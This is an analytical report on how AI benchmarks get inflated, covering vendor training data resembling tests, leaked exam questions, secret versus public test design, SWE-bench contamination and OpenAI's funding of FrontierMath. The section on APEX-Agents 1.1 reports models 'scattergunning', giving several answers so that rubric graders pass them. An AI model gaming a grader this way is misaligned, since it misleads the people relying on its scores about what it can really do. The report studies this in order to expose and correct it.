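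Surge has published two similar experiments. *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026) describes training GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer support department. In the other, Surge trained a Qwen model on office tasks such as editing spreadsheets and managing calendars. Surge tested both trained models on Toolathlon, on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service, and on BFCL, which checks whether a model calls software functions correctly.

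The table gives a rough transfer ratio for each second test, using percentage points instead of standard deviations.

| Training data | Gain on the seller's matching test | Second test | Gain on second test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, February | 21.9 (law tasks) | Toolathlon | 8.0 | 0.37 |
| | | GDPval | 7.7 | 0.35 |
| | | APEX (also by Mercor) | 5.7 | 0.26 |
| Surge, customer support | 11.4 | τ²-Bench Retail | 7.4 | 0.65 |
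| | | Toolathlon | 6.8 | 0.60 |
| | | BFCL Parallel | 4.5 | 0.40 |
| Surge, office tasks | 17.3 | Toolathlon | 9.6 | 0.55 |
| | | τ²-Bench | 5.3 | 0.31 |
| | | BFCL-V4 | 3.5 | 0.20 |

*Gains in percentage points. Ratios are calculated from the published gains.*

The ratios for Mercor are probably a little low because they use the February model's gain in law, its best field. The model's average gain across all three fields was probably smaller.

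All nine ratios are between zero and one, so some of each gain carried over. But a low ratio doesn't prove inflation here, because none of the second tests measures quite the same ability as the first. The highest ratios also tend to come from the tests that most resemble the training. Surge's customer support data helped most on simulated customer service. Its office tasks, which it sells as "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", helped most on Toolathlon. Surge counts Toolathlon as an external benchmark because none of the benchmark's tasks were in the training data, but the two are still similar. A vendor that chooses the second test can therefore influence the ratio.

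The GDPval result is the most relevant to Mercor's claim, since GDPval covers professional work and comes from another maker. It is also uncertain. Robinson's figures come from a single run. If that run used the 220 tasks OpenAI has released, the standard error of the difference would be nearly 5 points, or somewhat less if the two models tend to succeed on the same tasks. A gain of 7.7 points would then be suggestive but not conclusive.

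#### The September model in other settings

Mercor also ran its September models on the same 480 tasks in OpenCode, a very different harness in which agents work through code and file commands. Mercor reports that most of the improvement remained, especially in the smaller model. This is good evidence that the models hadn't merely learned the quirks of Mercor's tools. The test can't show whether they had learned to satisfy Mercor's rubrics, because it used the same rubrics.

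Both models also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has no law or banking tasks and uses a different harness. The smaller model again improved more, probably because it had come to rely on writing code.

Neither the February nor the September training made a clear difference to HLE or to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In February the model lost 1.3 points on HLE and gained 0.4 on GPQA, and neither change was statistically significant. These results suggest that the training did little harm, but they are almost no evidence of whether it taught the model to do professional work, since being good at legal work doesn't necessarily make someone better at physics questions.

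#### What the models seem to have learned

Robinson found that the February model's largest gains on APEX were in medicine and law, although its training data contained no medicine. Finance scores fell slightly, within the margin of error, even though the data included plenty of banking. If the model had mainly learned facts about each profession, a larger gain in finance than in medicine would be more likely.

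General working habits are a better explanation. Before training, GLM-4.7 often repeated broken commands or gave up because it couldn't find a file. After training, it averaged 43 steps per task, down from 72. In one medical task, both versions chose the right kinds of tests for a patient, but only the trained version's final answer kept important details, such as which veins to scan. Surge AI reached a similar conclusion about its own training data, finding that the trained model followed through on long tasks more reliably and that new knowledge of the field "played little role".

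Habits such as finding the right files and checking one's work are useful in any office, so the simplest version of the exam-coaching explanation is wrong. But vendors demonstrated these habits on fairly weak models. A leading model that already does both has less to gain from practicing them, and more of any further improvement might come from learning what the graders reward. Mercor's three runs don't show whether this happens, because none of them used a leading model.

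### Hedged answers and version 1.1

Including more detail also helps a model pass a rubric that only checks whether the right information is present. In early July 2026 Mercor discovered that models were taking advantage of this by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". For example, a banker has to choose whether a valuation uses the mean or the median of a group of companies. A model could calculate both and pass regardless of which one the rubric required.

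The benefit can be large. Suppose a task has four criteria, and the model has narrowed each one down to two equally likely answers. If it picks one answer for each, it has about a 6% chance of passing, but if it lists both, it will pass every time.

Mercor removed or withheld the scores of models that did this, and in September it released a revised benchmark with three changes:

- Experts checked the tasks in three rounds, kept 80 in each field and added missing information to the files, so that each task has one correct answer.
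- A new AI grader gives no credit for a criterion when the model hedges on it.
- The instructions tell models not to hedge and warn them about the penalty.

Some older models lost more than 20% on Pass@1 under the new grader despite the warning, while most newer ones lost nothing. In Mercor's trials, the new grader also wrongly failed 8.0% of the criteria that models had met, compared with 5.3% for a simpler grader. If those errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with four criteria would fail about 28% of the time, up from about 20%. The real figures are probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on the same difficult criteria.

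The revision also matters for the training runs, because all three used the original 480 tasks. The model trained in February gave final answers about three times as long as before. Foody and colleagues considered at the time whether it was "just scattergunning information" and decided it was not, because the increase was moderate. They also noted that many of the untrained model's answers were short only because it had failed to find the files. That argument is reasonable, but length is a poor test for hedging, since a model can add a second answer in a few words. If the practice tasks used the same kind of rubric, training would have directly rewarded hedging.

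Mercor deserves credit for finding and disclosing the flaw, even though this cast doubt on its earlier results. But the changes make progress over the year harder to measure. Scores rose overall when the tasks became clearer, so part of the increase since January comes from the clearer tasks. Mercor also now lists mean score as the main ranking measure on its leaderboard page, whereas Vidgen and colleagues used Pass@1. Mean scores are higher because they give partial credit, so readers need to check which measure a headline figure uses.

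The new version also rewards a habit that practice on similar tasks could easily teach. Many tasks now depend on preferences mentioned in old emails or chat messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched these on 93% of its attempts, but Kimi K3 did so on only about 15%, although it scored much better when it searched. A developer might train a model to read old messages because a new employee should do so, or because it's an easy way to gain points on this benchmark. A higher score wouldn't show which reason motivated the training.

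### How to find out

Law already has a candidate for an audit test, the Legal Agent Benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) reports that training GLM-5.1 in partnership with Harvey raised its score on the benchmark from 0.853 to 0.913, ahead of leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This result has the same limitation as Mercor's, because the benchmark's maker also helped with the training.

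Mercor and Harvey could address the problem by testing each other's models on their own benchmarks. If Mercor's model does well on Harvey's benchmark and Harvey's model does well on the APEX-Agents law tasks, both have probably learned something about legal work. If each does well only on its own company's benchmark, the training mostly taught it how to do that benchmark. Harvey isn't fully independent of Mercor, since it helped develop APEX-Agents and buys Mercor's data, but its tasks and rubrics would still provide a different measure of legal work.

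Outsiders could do half of this without Mercor's permission, because Mercor has published both September models and records of their attempts. A university could run the models on any suitable legal or financial benchmark, or apply the new grader to the recorded answers to see how much of the improvement came from hedging. It could also ask practising lawyers to compare answers from before and after training without knowing which was which.

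### The vendors' defence

He Yunzhong, the Scale AI researcher in the 钛媒体 interview, called the mass production of test-like data "bench-maxxing". But he argued that some resemblance is unavoidable. To improve a particular ability, a developer needs data focused on it, and that data will be related to any benchmark of the same ability. For example, a vendor couldn't sell useful legal data if it avoided all similarity to legal benchmarks.

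Sun Yiyou, a Berkeley researcher who works on Agents' Last Exam and took part in the same interview, went further. He thinks AI improved so quickly at programming partly because there were so many programming benchmarks to compete on. He sees nothing wrong with chasing a score if the tasks are worth doing, because the improvement will then help people at work. This is a good argument for building realistic benchmarks in more professions, but a weaker defense of how vendors train for them, because a model can learn to exploit the format and grader of even a realistic task.

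Mercor's main argument for doing both is that training models shows whether its data works. Foody and colleagues say the runs reveal why models fail and help the company decide where to use its experts. Customers benefit too, because they would otherwise have to buy expensive data without knowing whether it helped. Mercor has also published more than it had to, including its training code, which makes many of the criticisms here possible. But the practice tasks are still for sale, so outsiders can't easily judge how closely they resemble the test.

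When an audience member at the Sequoia event asked how Mercor prices data, Foody said customers care about improving their models and "want to be at the frontier on a given leaderboard". He said Mercor works backwards from how much this is worth to them and how many tasks it would take. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises "published gains on public benchmarks". Such customers may also want real ability, and a leaderboard is a convenient way to specify it. But a vendor that sets its prices by leaderboard position will be paid for inflating scores as well as for improving ability.

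The amount of training data sold can be much larger than the amount used in the published experiments. Foody said that some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month, about 26 times as many as Mercor used in September. The tasks cover many fields, and he didn't say how many resemble APEX-Agents.

### Do a vendor's customers rank higher?

There appears to be no published study showing that a vendor's customers rank higher on its benchmark than they otherwise would. Mercor's experiments show that its data can raise a model's score, but not how much of this data any laboratory bought or whether it changed the rankings.

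Comparing customers with non-customers would be difficult, because Mercor says all top five AI laboratories use its services. OpenAI and Anthropic are both customers, and their models lead APEX-Agents, but their models also lead many other benchmarks. Bennett and colleagues say the new ranking mostly agrees with those of other tests. That makes it less likely that the ranking of the leading laboratories is greatly distorted, but it wouldn't reveal an advantage they all shared over developers who bought nothing.

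A better study would use the amount and timing of purchases. If a laboratory licensed the matching tasks and its next model then made an unusually large gain on APEX-Agents, but not on other tests of the same work, the data probably inflated the model's score.

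## How do test questions leak, and does keeping them secret solve the problem?

A developer can prepare a model for a test by training it on similar tasks or, more directly, on the real questions. Exam questions have often leaked because publishers reused them and preparation companies collected them between uses. AI benchmarks leak more easily, since anyone who tests a commercial model normally has to send the questions to its developer. Keeping the questions secret reduces the problem, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions and the company that wrote them.

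### How exam questions leaked

#### Kaplan and the computerised GRE

In November 1993 ETS, which also ran the SAT, introduced a computerised version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance test for postgraduate study. The software was adaptive, meaning it chose harder questions for people who were doing well. Candidates could take the test on almost any day, because in theory no two would get the same exam. But ETS drew everyone's questions from one pool for almost a year, then switched to a second pool in October 1994.

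Kaplan, the largest American test preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the exam in the second half of 1994. It compiled about 200 questions from their memories and gave the list to ETS that December, according to Judge Motz's opinion in the resulting lawsuit, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (1997). Kaplan said it had 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), which implies a pool of only 250 to 290 questions.

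ETS had reason to expect this. FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating* cites court documents in which two ETS test developers warned, a year before the launch, that candidates might pass questions to a coaching school. ETS nevertheless assured New York legislators in May 1994 that it was using many pools at once.

After Kaplan's demonstration, ETS suspended the computerised test for a week, offered it less often until August 1995 and began to rotate its pools of questions. It also sued Kaplan for copyright infringement. Kaplan settled in 1998 by paying $150,000 and promising not to memorise ETS's questions again, according to *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998).

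Kaplan had a commercial interest in the outcome. ETS's president, Nancy Cole, said that computerised tests would make coaching less profitable, and Motz thought a jury could find that Kaplan wanted to delay the new exam while it developed a course. But there was no evidence that Kaplan had used the questions in its teaching, and the flaw was real whatever Kaplan's motives were. Cole admitted in a deposition that "one or two good memorizers" could have given the next candidate a substantial advantage.

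#### Reused SAT papers

The College Board often reused SAT questions in Asia that American students had already seen. A 2016 Reuters investigation, which Coconuts republished as *Students who took SATs in Hong Kong had seen questions before*, described how preparation schools there exploited this. The schools' contacts in the United States memorised or photographed the papers, and their staff collected what American teenagers wrote about the tests online. One student from Shanghai, who got a perfect score on a reading section, said that a booklet from his school had given him the answers to about half of it.

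According to an internal presentation from June 2013 obtained by Reuters, nine of the 18 SAT versions in stock had leaked at least in part. The College Board later used material from some of them, though in different countries from those where it had found the leaks. That was a weak safeguard because many Asian students travelled abroad to take the test.

The presentation also estimated how much business the College Board would lose to its competitor, the ACT, if it offered fewer test dates. The College Board cut test dates in South Korea, Egypt and Saudi Arabia but not in China, its largest market in the region. Reuters calculated that cutting dates in China would have cost it up to $1.5 million in a year. That is very little for an organisation with $841 million in revenue, so the figure is weak evidence that the College Board kept the dates for financial reasons. The College Board said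 it had no evidence of stolen test papers in China at the time.

The College Board (2016) told Reuters that its policy was to replace a leaked paper if there was time and to cancel the sitting if the leak was widespread. If it believed the leak was small, it said, it might go ahead and look for suspicious results afterwards. In January 2016 it cancelled the SAT in China and Macau after confirming that a paper was for sale.

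Reuse continued after the investigation. THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas* (2017) reports that the College Board cut the number of overseas test dates and audited more test centres, but did not promise to stop reusing papers. The SAT has since moved to laptops, with questions that vary between students. But The New York Times' *Students Are Finding New Ways to Cheat on the SAT* (2026) reports that apparent copies of recent questions have turned up on social media and on websites based mainly in China.

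#### A review course for doctors

In June 2010 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialist doctors in the United States, sanctioned 139 physicians for sharing or seeking exam questions through Arora Board Review, a preparation course in New Jersey. ABIM (2010) said the course had urged participants to send in questions from memory straight after the exam and had passed them on to later candidates.

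ABIM suspended some doctors' certification for up to five years and barred some uncertified doctors from the exam for at least a year. It also removed hundreds of questions from its pool. A single question can take two years to write, the board's president told Cantlupe (2010) in *A Shameful Silence Over Physician Exams*. A settlement permanently banned the course from collecting or selling the board's exam content.

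The board could punish leaks severely because doctors value their certification. A benchmark maker has less power. It can remove a model from a ranking, but it may never learn who put the questions into the training data.

### How publishers limit the damage

A larger pool of questions makes memorising less useful. Suppose a pool has N questions, and each of k people remembers m of them at random. On average, the share of the pool they expose between them is:

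share exposed = 1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If each person remembers 15 questions from a pool of 300, 20 people will expose almost two thirds of it. If the publisher has four such pools and gives each candidate one at random, the same 20 people will expose less than a quarter of the questions.

| People memorising | One pool of 300 questions | Four pools of 300 in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 6% |
| 20 | 64% | 22% |
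| 40 | 87% | 40% |

*Average share of all questions exposed if each person remembers 15.*

Real adaptive tests can leak faster than this, because the software tends to give the same questions to candidates of similar ability. Publishers therefore also limit how often each question appears. This slows organised memorising but can't stop it, as an ETS test designer noted before the launch.

The most reliable defence is to retire each question after one use, so that a copy doesn't help people who take later tests. However, a new version of the SAT cost about $1 million and took up to 30 months to develop, according to Reuters' sources. The College Board said that using each test only once might more than double the fee. Single use also wouldn't stop candidates in an early time zone from sending answers to those in a later one.

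A cheaper method is to show people suspected of stealing questions only questions that will soon be published. In 2016 the College Board moved people it suspected of not being real applicants from the first sitting of the redesigned SAT to a later one, whose questions it already planned to publish.

Publishers also look for unusual scores. After ETS found GRE questions on Chinese and Korean websites, it compared results from 40 countries. Verbal scores had risen significantly in only four places, and ETS suspended the computerised test there, according to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*.

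#### Why some questions have to return

Publishers can't simply replace every question, because they need to know whether a new test is harder than the old one. Adjusting scores for such differences is called equating, and one common method is to include some of the same questions in both tests.

Suppose last year's candidates got 60% on both the shared questions and the rest of their paper. This year's candidates also get 60% on the shared questions but only 55% on the new ones. The two groups seem equally able, so the new questions are probably harder, and the publisher raises this year's scores to compensate.

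If the shared questions leak, this year's candidates might get 65% on them. This will make the candidates seem more able, and the new questions harder, than they really are. The publisher will then raise all scores too much, including those of candidates who didn't cheat. A benchmark maker that replaces only some of its questions faces the same risk if developers have trained on the ones it keeps.

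### New York's truth-in-testing law

In 1979 New York took the opposite approach and required publishers of admissions tests to release the questions and correct answers within 30 days of giving students their scores, along with information about validity and scoring. The law exempted ungraded questions used to equate scores across versions of the test.

Its supporters wanted students to be able to learn from their mistakes and challenge wrong or biased answers. FairTest, for example, used disclosed questions to argue that the SAT was biased against women and minorities. The College Board and ETS strongly disagreed, but both sides could refer to the questions.

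The owner of the MCAT, an entrance test for medical schools, objected that disclosing its questions would require an expensive new test each time and that it would eventually run out of usable questions. The MCAT reused up to half its questions, and the owner of one preparation company had taken it eight times, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Ass'n of Am. Med. Colls. v. Mikaelian*. In January 1990 a federal judge decided that forcing the MCAT's owner to disclose its questions conflicted with copyright law. The judge noted that coaching companies could easily use disclosed questions, Education Week reported.

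Other publishers sued a few months later, arguing that the law had limited the number of test dates in New York. A supporter of the law replied that the publishers had cut the dates themselves "to punish the state", according to Education Week's *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law* (1990). A fall in test dates would fit either explanation, since publishers might cut them to save money or to pressure legislators.

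The current law is a compromise. It keeps the 30-day deadline, as the New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents* shows, but publishers can choose which papers to release promptly and file the others within three years, according to FindLaw. According to LegalFix, publishers need to disclose only one paper every three years for tests with fewer than 2,000 candidates a year in New York, and the filed papers are public records. The SAT survived decades of partial disclosure, so the prediction that publishers would run out of questions was too pessimistic, at least for a large test. Disclosure still cost publishers money, though, and a small publisher would find that harder to bear.

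In 1994, John Katzman, founder of the coaching company The Princeton Review, suggested that ETS could avoid the problem by publishing a very large pool of questions. He argued that no student could memorise the answers if a computer chose from 10,000 published questions instead of about 100 secret ones, according to Elon University. This might work for people, but developers can easily train an AI model on 10,000 questions.

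### Why AI tests are harder to protect

Running an AI benchmark on a commercial model even once sends every question to the developer's servers, whereas a human candidate leaves an exam remembering perhaps 15 questions. With an agent benchmark, the developer may also receive emails, spreadsheets and other files that the agent reads while it works.

The developer may keep a record of these requests. It could later train on them deliberately, or a team collecting useful prompts might include them in training data without realising that they came from a test. A contract can forbid this, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer has complied.

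The answers normally stay with the evaluator, which gives some protection. But a developer can hire experts to solve the questions, and if the evaluator uses another company's model to grade the answers, it has to send that company the rubric as well. Evaluators can avoid these risks only with models they can run on their own computers, such as open models.

#### Scale AI's first-exposure rule

Scale AI normally lets a developer enter a SEAL ranking only once with a given set of prompts. The limit applies to all of a developer's models together because the developer could train a later model on prompts that an earlier one received.

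Suppose a developer releases four models in a year, and Scale tests the first one. The other three normally can't enter the same ranking until Scale writes new prompts. In 2024 Scale planned to update the leaderboards several times a year, but it would need new prompts for almost every release to compare all four models fairly.

The exception for major launches makes the rule more practical, and Scale AI's warning on those results is helpful. But Scale decides which launches are major and whether the risk is low enough, and some of the developers most likely to benefit buy data from Scale.

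The rule also doesn't stop Scale from selling a developer training tasks that resemble the test. It only protects against the developer learning from its own records. Scale's claim that the datasets "can’t be gamed" was therefore too strong.

### What OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified

Some benchmarks are public from the start. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each of which requires a model to fix a fault in the code of one of 12 open-source projects. The original fixes are also public, so a model may have been trained on them.

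OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and recommended Scale's SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini reproduced the fix for one task from its identification number alone.

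GPT-5 had the correct fixes during these conversations and might have revealed some of them. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases and then reviewed the published examples by hand. The results are good evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised each model's score.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible without extra information. In one case, hidden tests required a setting that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. If prior exposure to such information explains all 31 successes, it added about 6 percentage points to the model's score.

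#### Faulty tests

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution and rejected others that worked.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention.
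- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for models. But the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full set, so a model that solved only the other tasks would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. By then, a higher score could easily have reflected memory or luck with faulty tests.

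OpenAI had a competitive interest in which coding benchmark people used, although it first found the problem in its own models. More importantly, other researchers can check its examples because the tasks are public. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, contamination would have been less likely, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding the faulty tests. Supporters of New York's law made the same argument about exams.

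### The Mercor breach

A benchmark maker can also lose its questions to hackers. In March 2026 attackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program that they had compromised for about 40 minutes. The blogger ajing, summarising press and security reports, describes a claimed theft of four terabytes of data, including source code, contractors' identity documents and video interviews, and 84 workspaces with tasks and rubrics that Mercor had made for AI laboratories. Mercor confirmed a breach, and Meta paused its work with the company.

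ajing also writes that the thieves took all the tasks, grading criteria and model answers for the APEX benchmarks. This is plausible, since the stolen workspaces reportedly had names such as "APEX_LEGAL" and "APEX_FINANCE". But it is less certain than the breach itself, because ajing relied on other people's analysis, not the stolen files, and cites no confirmation from Mercor that the benchmarks were included.

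Mercor had already published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with expert answers, so stealing those would have made little difference. The theft would matter more for private tasks and unreleased benchmarks. The possibility that a developer trained on the stolen material makes high scores harder to trust. But without evidence that any did, the blog goes too far in concluding that APEX results are now "meaningless" unless Mercor rebuilds the tests.

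According to the blog, Mercor kept its benchmark workspaces separate from its training-data workspaces to guard against contamination. The thieves apparently got both. This separation may prevent an employee from mixing test questions with training tasks, but it offers little protection if one break-in can reach everything.

Exam publishers face similar attacks. In November 2026 hackers using AI tools broke into the College Board's systems for creating accounts and applying for financial aid. The College Board (2026) said on 2 December that it had found no evidence of improper access to its store of test content, but its investigation was still under way.

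### Private questions with a public design

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private but making its design public. By content they mean the questions, the answers, the rule for comparing a model's output with the answers, and the method of combining results into a score. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

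For a legal benchmark, this would mean publishing a list of the kinds of work it covers and a study of whether high-scoring models do that work well. The cases and answers would remain secret. Buyers could then judge whether the test was relevant to them without developers seeing the questions.

#### The theory of deliberate opacity

Truong and colleagues argue for secrecy using economic models in which one party sets a test and another decides how to prepare for it. In one of these models, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, the tester hides how much each skill counts.

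Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between coding and legal work. Each unit improves a skill by one point, and coding counts for 80% of the score and legal work for 20%. If the developer knows this, it will put all its effort into coding and raise its score by 8 points. But if the maker flips a coin to decide which skill counts for 80%, working only on coding will raise the score by either 8 points or 2, while dividing the effort equally will always raise it by 5. Both strategies gain 5 points on average, so a developer that dislikes risk will work on both skills.

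The researchers found that this kind of randomness can beat any open rule when developers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the tester does. AI developers may not always dislike risk. If only first place attracts customers and investors, a developer might prefer to gamble on getting 8 points.

Braverman and Garg show, in another model, that a test may need some randomness to best balance accurate results against the effort spent trying to influence them. A hidden set of questions that changes between tests provides this randomness, because a developer can't predict exactly which questions its AI model will face.

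Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a scoring rule can make its decisions less accurate, particularly when the tester doesn't know what the people being scored think the rule is. In work by Bechavod and colleagues, groups whose members share information about a hidden rule learn different things about it, so some groups can improve more than others. A data vendor's customers might have a similar advantage over developers that can learn only from their own scores.

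#### Five tests compared

Truong and colleagues compare five tests to see how private content and public design work in practice:

| Test | Privacy of content | Openness of design | Trust in the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | Private | Extensively documented | Trusted |
| NIST face recognition tests | Medium to high | Moderate | High |
| Scale AI's SEAL | High | Low to moderate | Moderate |
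| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate | Medium to high |
| Stanford's HELM | Low | High | High |

*Ratings by Truong and colleagues, who describe the SAT in words instead of rating it.*

The College Board publishes detailed specifications for the SAT and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues treat the test as a model for AI, partly because each person can memorise only a little of it. But the leaks in Asia show that preparation companies can combine what many test-takers remember. This makes the SAT a less convincing example of how to keep questions secret, though it is still a good example of publishing a test's design.

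The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks companies to submit their face recognition software for testing, which lets it keep its test images secret. Evaluators of commercial AI models usually can't do the same with their questions. An AI developer could offer this protection by letting an evaluator run its model on computers separate from its own, but it would have to trust the evaluator not to leak the model.

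Chatbot Arena's users constantly submit new questions, which makes the questions hard to memorise. But developers know how the ranking works and can choose which scores the public sees. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 and published only the strongest result. Keeping questions private doesn't prevent this kind of selection.

HELM, a set of tests from Stanford University, publishes nearly all its questions, model outputs and scoring programs. Outsiders can repeat the tests and look for mistakes, but developers can also train on the questions.

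#### Are the grading rules content or design?

The proposal is unclear about how much of the grading a maker should publish. Truong and colleagues first classify the rules for scoring answers as content, which they say should stay private. Later they classify scoring criteria and methods as design, which they say should be public.

If the maker of a professional benchmark publishes its general grading rules, every developer can train a model to satisfy them, but if it hides the rules and sells training tasks with similar rubrics, only its customers can. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the general rules and some examples but keep the rubric for each question in use private. That would reduce the customers' advantage, though it would also make it easier for every developer to train models for the test.

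### Who can check a secret test?

When a data vendor keeps its own test secret, outsiders can't check whether the questions are sound or whether similar ones appear in the training data it sells. They have to trust the vendor, which has a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues raise this concern about Scale AI.

Publishing a test's design wouldn't reveal an overlap between its hidden questions and the training tasks its vendor sells. The vendor could accurately describe what the test measures, its experts and its validity studies while selling tasks that closely resembled the hidden questions. To find the resemblance, someone would have to examine both the test and the training data.

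The comparison of five tests also suggests that openness isn't the only source of trust. Truong and colleagues rate NIST's design as only moderately open but trust in the agency as high, which they attribute to its lack of a commercial stake. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of openness and independence, but a vendor that copied NIST's secrecy would still have a commercial stake.

Secrecy can also favour the companies being tested over the people trying to check them. After the test is first run on its model, a developer may have every question in its records, while a university researcher still has none. The imbalance is greater if the developer also has direct access to the test, as OpenAI did with much of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark it had paid for.

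Publishing questions once they are no longer in use would let outsiders look for faulty answers, and a customer that had bought training data could check it for near-copies of the old questions. But these checks would come after the scores had influenced buyers and investors. To run them while a test is still in use, an outside reviewer would need confidential access to both the questions and the vendor's training data.

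## What happens when the laboratories being measured pay for the measurement?

AI laboratories can influence a test of their own models by paying for it, deciding who may run the models, and limiting what the testers publish. The best-known case is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded without the public knowing. There is no good evidence that OpenAI's access to the problems raised its scores, but the arrangement made those scores harder to trust.

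### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems unpublished. The best models at the time solved no more than 2% of them. The paper describing the benchmark didn't mention OpenAI.

On 20 December OpenAI announced a new model, o3, with a score of 25.2%. The same day, a new version of the paper thanked OpenAI for "their support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

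Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that an Epoch contractor complained online in January 2025 that contributing mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked how far the company had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. OpenAI did not answer a similar question from Meyer before the article appeared.

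Epoch AI then explained the contract in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing as a held-out set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

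#### Was the funding hidden?

Epoch did not disclose OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath until about six weeks after the benchmark's November launch. It needed OpenAI's permission to do so. It asked before the launch but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for their work. But its director admits in *What is Epoch?* (Epoch AI, 2025) that Epoch disclosed the relationship only to those who asked. OpenAI was responsible for the public secrecy, but Epoch was responsible for agreeing to it and for telling contributors less than the contract allowed.

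The December acknowledgement also left out the fact that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the answers, which was the most important thing to know when judging o3's score. Epoch didn't explain this until January.

#### Could OpenAI have gained from its access?

OpenAI could have trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said the company had agreed not to, but only verbally, and outsiders had no way to check.

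As Besiroglu described it, the agreement covered only the use of the FrontierMath materials in training. OpenAI could still have used the problems without training on them, for example by testing many versions of a model and keeping the best, or by hiring mathematicians to write similar problems for training.

Choosing the best-scoring version of the model can't explain much of o3's result. If a model solves 25% of 180 problems, the benchmark's size at an early stage, the standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 180), or about 3.2 percentage points. Picking the luckiest of ten equally good versions of the model would add about 5 points, but o3 scored 23 points higher than earlier models. Practising on similar problems might have helped more, although it would probably also have taught the model some mathematics.

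Competitors had none of these opportunities, so the arrangement was unfair to them even if OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI had also run the December test itself. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on held-out problems.

#### Is there evidence that it did gain?

In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) treated the gap between this score and OpenAI's own as a reason to examine AI benchmarks more closely. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives some ordinary explanations. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power, or the early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

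The gap is poor evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. OpenAI also had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test, so a model that had memorised them should have done well there too.

Comparisons with held-out problems are more useful. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level), but solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4 (research level), OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch held out the other 20.

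Epoch AI published Tier 4 results for two earlier OpenAI models in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
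| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had held out, which is the opposite of what contamination would normally produce. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 percentage points better on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The standard error of that difference is about 7.6 points, so the result is compatible with no advantage or with one of up to 25 points.

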